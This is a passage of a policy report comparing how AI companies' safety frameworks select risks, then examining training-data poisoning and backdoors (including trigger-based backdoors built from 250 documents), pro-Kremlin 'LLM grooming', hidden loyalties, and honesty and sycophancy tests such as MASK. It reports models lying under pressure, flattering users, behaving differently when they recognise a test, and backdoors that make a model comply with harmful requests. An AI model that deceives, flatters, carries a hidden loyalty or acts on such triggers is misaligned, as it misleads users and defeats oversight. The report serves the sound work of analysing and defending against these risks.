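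On 5 November OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Those numbers don't establish the rating by themselves, because the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do without human intervention, and researchers were using this one as a tool.

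The fifth step is to decide on safeguards. Staff write a report on how the harm could still happen, either through a malicious user or through a model that causes it on its own. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. They can also lower the requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

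For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results in each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model, all of which it may summarize or redact. This framework does not require the company to publish the model's rate of false medical answers, though another OpenAI document might include it.

### OpenAI's two frameworks in 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had said in April 2025 that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. But it rated Astra Critical two weeks after the announcement, in a post that still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new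 framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the five criteria seem to have stayed in place at least until 9 November. OpenAI described stronger safeguards for Astra in its September post, so it may believe it had met the condition for continuing development.

An earlier change in 2026 widened the list of dangers more. On 28 May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers the four risks that the Code makes compulsory, including harmful manipulation. It also counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

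The new framework sets three capability tiers each for weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. Harmful manipulation is on OpenAI's list of systemic risks but has no tiers, so reviewers have no threshold to compare a model with. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

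A framework can follow the outline of these laws without making models much safer. In November, METR (2025) published a framework template based mainly on the EU Code, and warned that it did not believe the template's example language would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of threshold. In an essay of 30 November 2026, it called perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

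A perplexity threshold could trigger a review before anyone had identified a specific danger. However, reviewers could not tell from perplexity alone whether the model had become better at chemistry or at contract law. The threshold would also be nearly useless for detecting a backdoor, because a model that misbehaves only after one rare phrase predicts ordinary text about as well as one without a backdoor.

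### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose

Anthropic explains its choice of dangers mainly by priority. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* concentrates on the "catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and leaves other legal obligations to separate documents. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, used this phrase, and the policy still included it in August. The policy's first section recommends what the whole AI industry should do when models reach certain capabilities. These capabilities include helping people make chemical or biological weapons, being in a position to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automating research.

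Anthropic revised one of these thresholds, the one for AI research, within six weeks. Readers had found its definition unclear, particularly a passage about AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1 on 2 April. Anthropic described the change as minor, but the definition's wording affects when a model would need stronger protections.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities". Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without extra protection may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed their definitions in September 2025 to the threats that warrant its most rigorous oversight, and in April 2026 it added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas.

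| Framework | How the company chooses dangers | Resulting categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Five criteria, including thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Research: nuclear and radiological; long-range autonomy; self-replication; undermining safeguards; sandbagging |
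| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Legal requirements in California and the EU | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation (no tiers) |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | The catastrophic risks it prioritizes most | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated research |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Severe risks from high-impact capabilities | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |

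None of the four has a category for training-data integrity or for ordinary false answers. A company may still work on these elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, covers honesty in its Model Spec, a public guide to how its models should behave. Under the October 2026 revision, models should be open about what they know and don't know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the revised guide.

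### An illustration: three dangers under three rules

In the first of three invented cases, a model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen. In the second, the poisoned coding model from the invented charter writes a faulty password check whenever it sees a certain comment. In the third, an assistant answers 100 million questions about an election with a 1 percent error rate, giving one million false answers.

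| Danger | OpenAI's five criteria | California's SB 53 | EU definition of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | In | In, if the toll could exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries | In, and compulsory under the Code |
| Backdoor | Probably out | Out if people carry out the attack; perhaps in if the model does | Uncertain |
| Election answers | Out | Out | Uncertain |

The pathogen meets all of OpenAI's criteria. Biologists can describe each step from the model's advice to an outbreak and test how much the model helps with each. A contagious disease could kill thousands, few novices could have made one with the tools of 2021, and nobody can take back a virus once it is spreading. SB 53 covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a single release could easily exceed the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The EU's Code treats the danger as systemic without requiring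 the developer to argue that it is.

The backdoor is a harder case. It is plausible, and an attacker could use it to do damage before anyone noticed. It might also be severe, because about 100 successful attacks on banks would do $200 billion in damage if each cost $2 billion. Whether the backdoor is net new is debatable, because attackers were already hiding malicious code in shared software by 2021. But OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, and one poisoned model could write code for thousands of companies.

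The main obstacle is measurement, because OpenAI's tests are meant to draw out a model's greatest capability, but the testers do not know which comment activates the backdoor. A model could contain it whatever its scores on the cyber tests. The Research Category for undermining safeguards comes close to covering this danger, since it includes a model that plants vulnerabilities in safeguards code. But that category concerns a model's ability and tendency to undermine its own safeguards, and here an outsider has tampered with the model to attack other people's software.

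SB 53 would probably not cover the coding model, because people would carry out the attacks. If the same poisoned files had gone into an agent that broke into a bank when it read the comment, without meaningful human oversight, the attack could qualify once the damage exceeded $1 billion. The law would treat the two cases differently because the developer had given the agent more freedom to act, even though the same files caused both attacks.

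The EU definition of systemic risk requires that the harm can spread at scale and that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The backdoor easily meets the first condition, because every business that builds on the model inherits the fault. It may not meet the second, because someone could poison a small, old model in the same way. The developer of a frontier model could use that argument to leave the backdoor off its list of systemic risks. A regulator could reply that companies let only the best models write their security code, so the serious version of the harm does depend on advanced capabilities.

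The election assistant falls far short of OpenAI's severity criterion. A million false answers would cause $200 billion in damage only if each cost $200,000 on average, and would kill 2,000 people only if one in every 500 were fatal. Most would do much less harm. A voter might go to the wrong polling station and then find the right one, or wrongly believe for a week that a candidate opposed a tax. The definition covers only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so misinforming many voters doesn't count unless it leads to one of those.

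The assistant's errors are the easiest of the three dangers to measure. If testers checked a random sample of 10,000 answers and found 100 wrong, they could put the true error rate between about 0.8 and 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. They would still not know how those errors affected the election. A million mistakes scattered over every party and topic might largely cancel out. But if 2 percent of them gave the wrong registration deadline in one closely divided region, 20,000 people there could lose their chance to vote, which might be more than the winning margin. An error rate alone doesn't meet OpenAI's criterion that tests track the potential for severe harm.

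Whether this harm can be remedied depends on when the company corrects the error. If it has given people the wrong registration deadline, it can correct the mistake a month before the real deadline, but a correction the day after comes too late to help.

The election answers meet none of SB 53's criteria, since they are a million separate events, cause no mass injury or comparable property damage, and involve none of the listed kinds of conduct. The EU definition is broader, because it covers harm to society and fundamental rights, and the assistant reaches a very large number of people. But the errors would not count as harmful manipulation under the Code, because that category concerns strategic distortion, and a developer could again argue that older models make the same mistakes. The developer would have to consider the danger among its other possible risks, but could then decide that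 it was not systemic.

Capability thresholds also miss a danger like this one because the harm comes from the model's remaining mistakes and from how many people trust it. Suppose the next version of the assistant is twice as accurate, with an error rate of 0.5 percent, but becomes so popular that it answers 400 million questions. It will give two million false answers, twice as many as before, and its users will probably check fewer of them. A test of the model alone would still show an improvement.

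### Size of harm and ease of measurement

Of OpenAI's five criteria, only severity directly concerns how large a harm is. Plausibility sets a rough minimum for how likely it is. The requirement that a harm be irremediable is somewhat related to size, because damage that nobody can repair keeps accumulating. Whether people feel the harm at once is much less related, because a slow harm can eventually hurt as many people as a fast one. But a fast harm leaves little time to respond, which is a good reason to prepare safeguards in advance.

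Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and another is certain to give wrong drug doses that kill 100 patients a year across different hospitals. Each would be expected to kill 100 people in the first year. The disaster could qualify for review under OpenAI's criteria, but the dosing errors would have to continue for at least 20 years to kill "thousands", and hospitals would probably have noticed and fixed them by then. That chance of correction is the best argument for treating the two differently. The argument is weaker when the harm itself makes correction less likely, for example because doctors have stopped checking the model's answers.

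The "net new" criterion concerns whether AI is responsible for a danger more than how large the danger is. If a criminal could do the same thing with a search engine, withholding the model prevents little harm. Fixing the comparison at 2021 also stops a developer from comparing each model only with its predecessor and concluding each time that it adds little danger. But the criterion can give an unusual harm priority over a familiar one that AI makes somewhat worse, even if the familiar one does more damage in total.

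Measurability is a sensible criterion because reviewers cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold that nobody can test. But it is unrelated to how severe the harm would be. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its main list to the Research Categories without arguing that a nuclear explosion would be less harmful than a cyber-attack. The company explained that much of the necessary information is classified and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting.

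What a company can measure also depends on which tests it is willing to fund. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, but a Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new manipulation tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). xAI's framework includes a measure of honesty. These tests may poorly predict effects on a whole society, but OpenAI accepts imperfect substitutes in other areas, such as using its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons too.

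OpenAI also applied the criteria more generously to self-improvement than to persuasion, which it dropped in the same revision. A model that speeds up AI research would cause severe harm only indirectly, if new capabilities arrive faster than people can control them, and OpenAI describes the consequences as hard to predict. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's case for dropping persuasion entirely unconvincing. He also reported that OpenAI's o3 model, in an evaluation of the argument, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category. The framework would have allowed that, since a Research Category needs only the potential to contribute to severe harm. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think self-improvement more dangerous, but those reasons are not in the five criteria, so someone at the company had to judge which long and uncertain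 chain of causes to take seriously.

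## Training-data integrity

Developers train frontier models on huge amounts of text, much of it copied from websites they do not control. None of the four company frameworks compared above has a category for the integrity of that data. A reviewer who wanted to examine it could ask four questions:

- Origin: where did the data come from, and can the developer show how it got there?
- Tampering: did anyone plant or alter material to change how the model behaves?
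- Accuracy: are the statements in the data true?
- Hidden loyalty: did someone inside the company use the data to make the model secretly serve a particular person or group?

Training data can pass one integrity check and still fail another. A hospital might supply genuine, fully documented records in which a nurse once typed the wrong dose. That data has a known origin and nobody tampered with it, but it is inaccurate. An engineer could also try to give a model a hidden loyalty by adding training examples in which it advises government officials and slightly favours companies that the developer's founder owns. Every statement in the examples could be true, and the developer's records would correctly list the examples as its own work. If the founder had ordered the change, the engineer would not have broken the developer's access rules either.

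### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning the models they studied took a nearly constant number of samples, regardless of how much training data the models had. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which implied that larger models were harder to poison because they train on more data. Most of the team worked at AISI, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

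Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to create a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

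The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the fine-tuning data, which developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant, so that the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The model with the fine-tuning backdoor also did about as well on standard benchmarks as one without it, so a reviewer relying on benchmarks would have missed the backdoor.

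After this study, developers can no longer assume that a model's size protects it, but the study does not show that anyone could backdoor a current commercial model. Frontier models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The behaviours tested, producing gibberish and switching language, were also simple, and Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complex one, such as writing faulty password checks, would need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the main phase of training survives the safety training that follows. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits them with showing that it does, but Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. In the language experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

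Developers filter the data they collect from the web, which might remove planted material before training. In later work, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much planted content gets through collection and filtering, and concluded that poisoning through ordinary web pages is feasible. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six data-level defences and concluded that poisoning can survive this type of defence. One of the six used an AI model to judge samples, and in one version the researchers gave that model a full description of the attack, which a real developer would not have.

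### Propaganda seeded for chatbots

Someone who wants chatbots to repeat a false claim could, without using a trigger, publish it on many websites and wait for developers to collect it. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, named this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers applied the term to the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material, and described influencing chatbots as the network's "potential intent".

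The network had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing so many articles for so few readers would make sense if the network was writing for machines, but also if it was a propaganda office paid by the article.

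In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 percent of their answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy also cites 207 false claims and seems to say the chatbots repeated all of them. Since NewsGuard tested only 15 stories, 207 is more likely the number of false claims it had traced to the network.

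A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, disputed the 33 percent figure. It criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to label it disinformation. In April 2025, the researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots and ran each one four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support disinformation.

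The researchers blamed data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in answers to very specific questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, where a search engine would find little else. The researchers called their results preliminary, and the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, so a different choice of chatbots could have changed the headline figure considerably.

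The two explanations are compatible. A propagandist would do best to write about a subject that nobody else covers, and the study acknowledges that people can create data voids on purpose. An article in Lawfare argued that some chatbot errors come from falsehoods that were already widespread, and others from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

It is also unclear whether any of this involves training data. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard as writing that the network was infiltrating "the retrieved data" of chatbots. A chatbot with web search can repeat a page it retrieves while answering, even if its model never trained on that page. The developer can block a bad site from search immediately, but may have to retrain a model that has already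 learned the false claim. Neither NewsGuard nor its critics examined the developers' training data. Asking each chatbot the same questions with search turned off would have helped to separate the two causes.

### American and allied guidance

American agencies have published detailed advice on poisoned data, but it is voluntary. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies the known attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. Staff of the American and British institutes helped write it. It covers poisoned data and models that someone deliberately corrupted before distributing them, but not inaccuracy that no attacker caused. A wrong drug dose that someone planted in the training data would therefore be covered, but the same dose copied from an outdated textbook would not.

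Vassilev and colleagues recommended that data publishers attach a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Developers can then check that they downloaded what the publisher released, but not whether it was poisoned before release. Developers can also filter the data, though Vassilev and colleagues warned that finding poisoned samples in a large collection "may be very difficult". They also suggested treating a model as an untrusted part of a larger system and limiting the damage its output can do. A company following this advice would have a person check all security code a model writes, which would catch some faulty password checks, whatever their cause.

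In May 2025 the NSA and two other American agencies, with the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain, issued *AI Data Security*, which comes closer to answering all four questions. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends keeping a permanent log of where data came from and what happened to it. It also recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the change digitally, and that organisations protect data against tampering by insiders as well as outside attackers. It treats the deliberate insertion of false information as a kind of poisoning and recommends fact-checking. The signatures would help expose an employee who gave a model a hidden loyalty without permission. They would be less effective against the founder in the earlier example, because the engineer would sign the change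 as an ordinary piece of work.

The guidance suggests that customers consider requiring suppliers to certify that a model or dataset is "free from known compromised data". A developer that had never looked for compromised data could honestly sign such a certificate. The agencies also suggest that developers show how well their filters work, which would be a better test. They describe filtering at this scale as a "best-effort endeavor", and advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use data collected from across the web.

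Some of the NSA guidance looks weaker in light of the results Souly and colleagues published five months later. The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked however much clean data surrounded them. It also advises operators that a gradual decline in performance probably comes from natural changes in the data, while an abrupt one suggests an attack, but a backdoored model would show neither until the trigger appeared in its input.

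A month after Lutnick told CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, the AI Action Plan repeated the instruction. It called for the centre to assess the security weaknesses and foreign influence that these systems might bring into critical infrastructure and the rest of the economy. It separately listed data poisoning as a threat to the government's own AI systems, especially in defence.

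There is a reasonable case for starting with foreign models. A hostile government could order a developer to build in a backdoor and keep it secret, whereas an American developer that discovered one would probably want help removing it. But the poisoning study gives no reason to think that American models are safer from outsiders, who can plant pages online where every developer that collects web data can pick them up. The centre can download open Chinese models and examine their internal workings, but it usually cannot see their training data.

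### The EU's data duties

The EU AI Act's most explicit duties on data quality and poisoning are in Articles 10 and 15. They apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and not to general-purpose models as such. Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect data, take account of its origin, and use data that is relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

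The EU AI Act deals less clearly with hidden loyalties, where a model is trained to secretly serve a particular person or group. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they behave. An engineer who changes the training data on the founder's orders is neither unauthorised nor a third party. The article's wording on data poisoning is broader, and a regulator could try to rely on it, but would have to argue that a company's changes to its own training data can count as an attack.

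The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. National regulators will then be able to demand full access to the data a developer used to train and test a high-risk system, if their work requires it. Most review bodies lack this right. If a bank built its loan software on a frontier model, the regulator could inspect the examples the bank added, but the bank could not hand over the data the model's original developer used, because it would never have had it.

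For general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, the summary lists the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken. It is meant to help people such as copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. The summary shows roughly where the data came from, but 250 planted documents on an obscure site would probably not appear in it, and the listing of a familiar site would not show whether someone had altered its pages. Developers must also keep technical documentation on the sources of their data and how they cleaned it. The AI Office can request this documentation, which would be a better starting point for an official who wanted to know whether a developer had looked for tampering.

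### China's standard for training data

China's government has published far more exact instructions. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that already measured data by the share of samples containing none of 31 listed risks, as ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* records. GB/T marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the official filing and registration of AI services that can influence public opinion, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

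The standard sets these numerical tests:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | The developer excludes a source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of each type | 98 percent acceptable |
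| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | It refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | It refuses no more than 5 percent |

The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for its filters and update it every week. It updates its banks of test questions every month.

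The standard requires developers to document where their data came from, with collection records for data they gather themselves, contracts for data they buy, and licences for open datasets. Assessors check samples of all three. Developers that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio. The standard's term for "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

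The rules on accuracy are looser. Someone must check a sample from each batch of data labeled for ordinary tasks, and workers redo the batch if the sample contains errors. The developer must also have technical measures to reduce mistakes in the model's output and bring its answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The standard sets no threshold for this, and mainstream perception can be wrong.

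The standard requires the developer to inspect its model regularly for backdoors and deal with any it finds. Assessors check that the developer has a method for this and has kept records, but the standard does not specify what the method must detect. The standard has no rule specifically on hidden loyalties. It does require that the people who review data labels be different from those who write them, and at least one reviewer must approve every label used for safety training. Those rules would make it harder for an employee acting alone to slip in biased examples.

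Most of the tests depend on the definition of illegal and unhealthy content, which covers 29 kinds, among them promotion of terrorism, discrimination by sex or age, and violations of privacy. It also includes incitement to subvert state power, harm to the "national image", and anything that undermines national unity. A truthful article about a government failure could therefore count against a data source in the same way as a call to violence, and a dataset could pass because the developer had removed accurate reporting.

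The refusal tests reinforce these rules by including questions that a model must answer about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. To pass both the refusal and the content tests, a model has to discuss these subjects in acceptable terms rather than refuse to discuss politics. A companion standard deals only with training data. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the 2024 draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* and notes that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The government issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text.

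The sampling works well for problems that are common in the data, but it would be nearly useless against the kind of poisoning that Souly and colleagues studied. If all the documents in their largest dataset were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.6 percent chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents. A dataset could also pass with 160 unacceptable items in the sample. The software check covers much more of the data and would include about 25 of the poisoned documents on average. But it looks for the listed risks, and a file that teaches a model to write bad password checks may contain none of them.

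How strictly companies follow the standard is uncertain. The Georgetown centre, which also translated this document, questions whether the stricter measures are enforceable given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and the speed at which they release new models.

### What a reviewer can find without the data

A reviewer with only the finished model can answer parts of all four questions, but seldom the part that would explain what went wrong.

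| Question | From the finished model | From the data and the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passages the model has memorized may identify a few sources | Collection logs, contracts and licences |
| Tampering | A backdoor, if testers guess the trigger or find signs of it in the model's internal workings | Suspicious files, and files that changed after collection |
| Accuracy | The error rate on questions with known answers | Which false statements the model learned, and where they came from |
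| Hidden loyalty | Consistent favouritism, if testers compare the right people or companies | Who added which examples, and on whose instructions |

Reviewers checking a model's accuracy may need only the finished model. A health regulator, for example, can demand that a developer correct a wrong dose without knowing which web page caused it. Checking for tampering with the training data requires far more access. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when developers apply them. Defences used before training remove suspicious samples, so they require access to the data. Those used during or after training require access to the model's internal workings, and those used after training also require a small set of data known to be clean. A reviewer who can only type prompts therefore cannot use any of these defences.

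Reviewers with access to the training data can still miss poisoned material. Souly and colleagues argued that defenders have an advantage, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned material first and the defender can then study both the data and the model. They also cited research in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data, so a reviewer searching the data for that response would not find it. Defenders have the advantage only if someone has the time and permission to examine the model as well.

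An outside body could test a developer's defences without reading billions of documents. It could add a few hundred harmless marked files to data the developer is about to filter, then count how many pass the filter. The developer would have to agree to this and remove the remaining marked files before training. A poor result would be better evidence than a certificate about known compromised data, though it would not prove that anyone had poisoned an earlier model.

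Company committees could ask for tests like this, although their published terms do not require it. Neither Jennings's conditions for OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's 2023 description of its trust mentions training-data integrity, but the OpenAI committee's authority over safety and security in model development is broad enough to cover it. A hidden loyalty would be the hardest case for either body, because the executives who prepare its briefings might have ordered the loyalty themselves. Members would need evidence that had not passed through those executives, such as a signed log of every change to the data or testimony from the engineer who made the change.

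## Truthfulness and honesty of model output

A reviewer can test a model's answers without seeing its training data, but has to decide what to compare the answers with. Truthfulness tests compare them with the facts, honesty tests with what the model seems to believe, and sycophancy tests with the answer the same model gives when the user has expressed no opinion. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

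### How the tests work

To measure truthfulness, testers ask questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right, gets wrong or declines to answer. If they ask what year Norway and Sweden dissolved their union, 1905 is right and 1814, the year the union began, is wrong. The testers must decide whether declining should lower a model's score. They also need a correct answer key, which is much harder to write for the causes of a recession than for a date.

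MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is an honesty test with 1,000 questions. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), testers record the model's answer in a scenario that gives it an incentive to lie, ask it neutrally to find out what it believes, and compare the two answers. For example, they might tell the model to act as a tobacco company's press assistant and, posing as a journalist, ask whether smoking causes lung cancer. If the model answers that the link is unproven, but says under neutral questioning that smoking does cause cancer, it has lied. A model that believed the link was unproven would pass.

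*The MASK Benchmark*, a post introducing the benchmark, reported that models lied 20 to 60 percent of the time under pressure. More capable models had more accurate beliefs but were not necessarily more honest. Instructing models to "always be honest" improved their honesty by about 12 percent, but many still lied.

To measure sycophancy, xAI asks a question twice, once neutrally and once with misleading information from the user, and calculates how much the model's accuracy falls. For example, a model might correctly answer that 51 is not prime because it is 3 times 17. A sycophantic model would change its answer if the tester added, "I teach mathematics, and I'm certain that 51 is prime."

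That method works only for questions with a right answer, so it would miss a model that praises every user's business plan. Anthropic uses an auditing tool called Petri 2.0, which scores behaviours such as sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Because the score combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, a score of 2 can't be converted into a percentage of bad answers or compared directly with xAI's figures.

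### Scores in 2026

Developers publish test results in documents called model cards or system cards. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, both from 2026, contain the following results, where lower is better:

| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty, on questions derived from MASK | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Sycophancy | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Epistemic bias | 20.4% | Not reported |

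The dishonesty rate almost tripled from one model to the next, but both rates are far below those in the original MASK results. This is partly because xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, since role-play is not lying, but it means the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

xAI also trains its models to avoid these behaviours. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), another AI model judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and xAI reduces the reward accordingly. The resulting model may be more honest, or may only have learned which answers the judge penalizes. xAI has acknowledged a related problem, that a model may change its behaviour if it recognizes a test.

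The sycophancy scores are so low that they barely distinguish one model from another. At 0.01 percent, the model loses about one correct answer in 10,000 when the user gives misleading information. Human testers can notice problems that don't show up in such a score. In April 2026, Anthropic's expert testers found Claude Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", although its Petri score for sycophancy was good, according to a press article reposted as soundtech2's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Anthropic has since released newer models.

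Epistemic bias is xAI's term for favouring one side of a contentious issue, or giving opinions where the model should stay neutral. To measure it, testers ask the same question in opposing ways and compare the answers. Grok 4.5 showed this bias in about a fifth of cases, which xAI described as "contained".

A low dishonesty score does not mean a model is usually right. On xAI's version of DeepSearchQA, which tests how well models find answers by searching, Grok 4.5 answered only 38.4 percent of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 40.7 percent correctly.

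No honesty or sycophancy result in the Grok model cards automatically holds back a release. xAI tracks dishonesty as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", but treats its biology and chemistry tests as "safety-threshold evaluations". Managers could still delay a model that lied too often, but they would have to decide what rate was too high.

### The honesty threshold that xAI dropped

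xAI used to have a number for this. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, treated deception and sycophancy as tendencies that may increase the risk of losing control of a model. To be acceptable for release, a model had to have a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK. One that lied in answer to 499 of the 1,000 questions would have passed, and since the models in the original tests lied 20 to 60 percent of the time, many could have met the threshold without any improvement.

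*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". The tobacco example supports this objection, because the model in that example lies when its operator wants it to. Anyone worried about loss of control would want to know whether a model lies to its operator for its own reasons. The post also reported that Grok Code Fast 1, an xAI coding model, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent and that xAI released it anyway.

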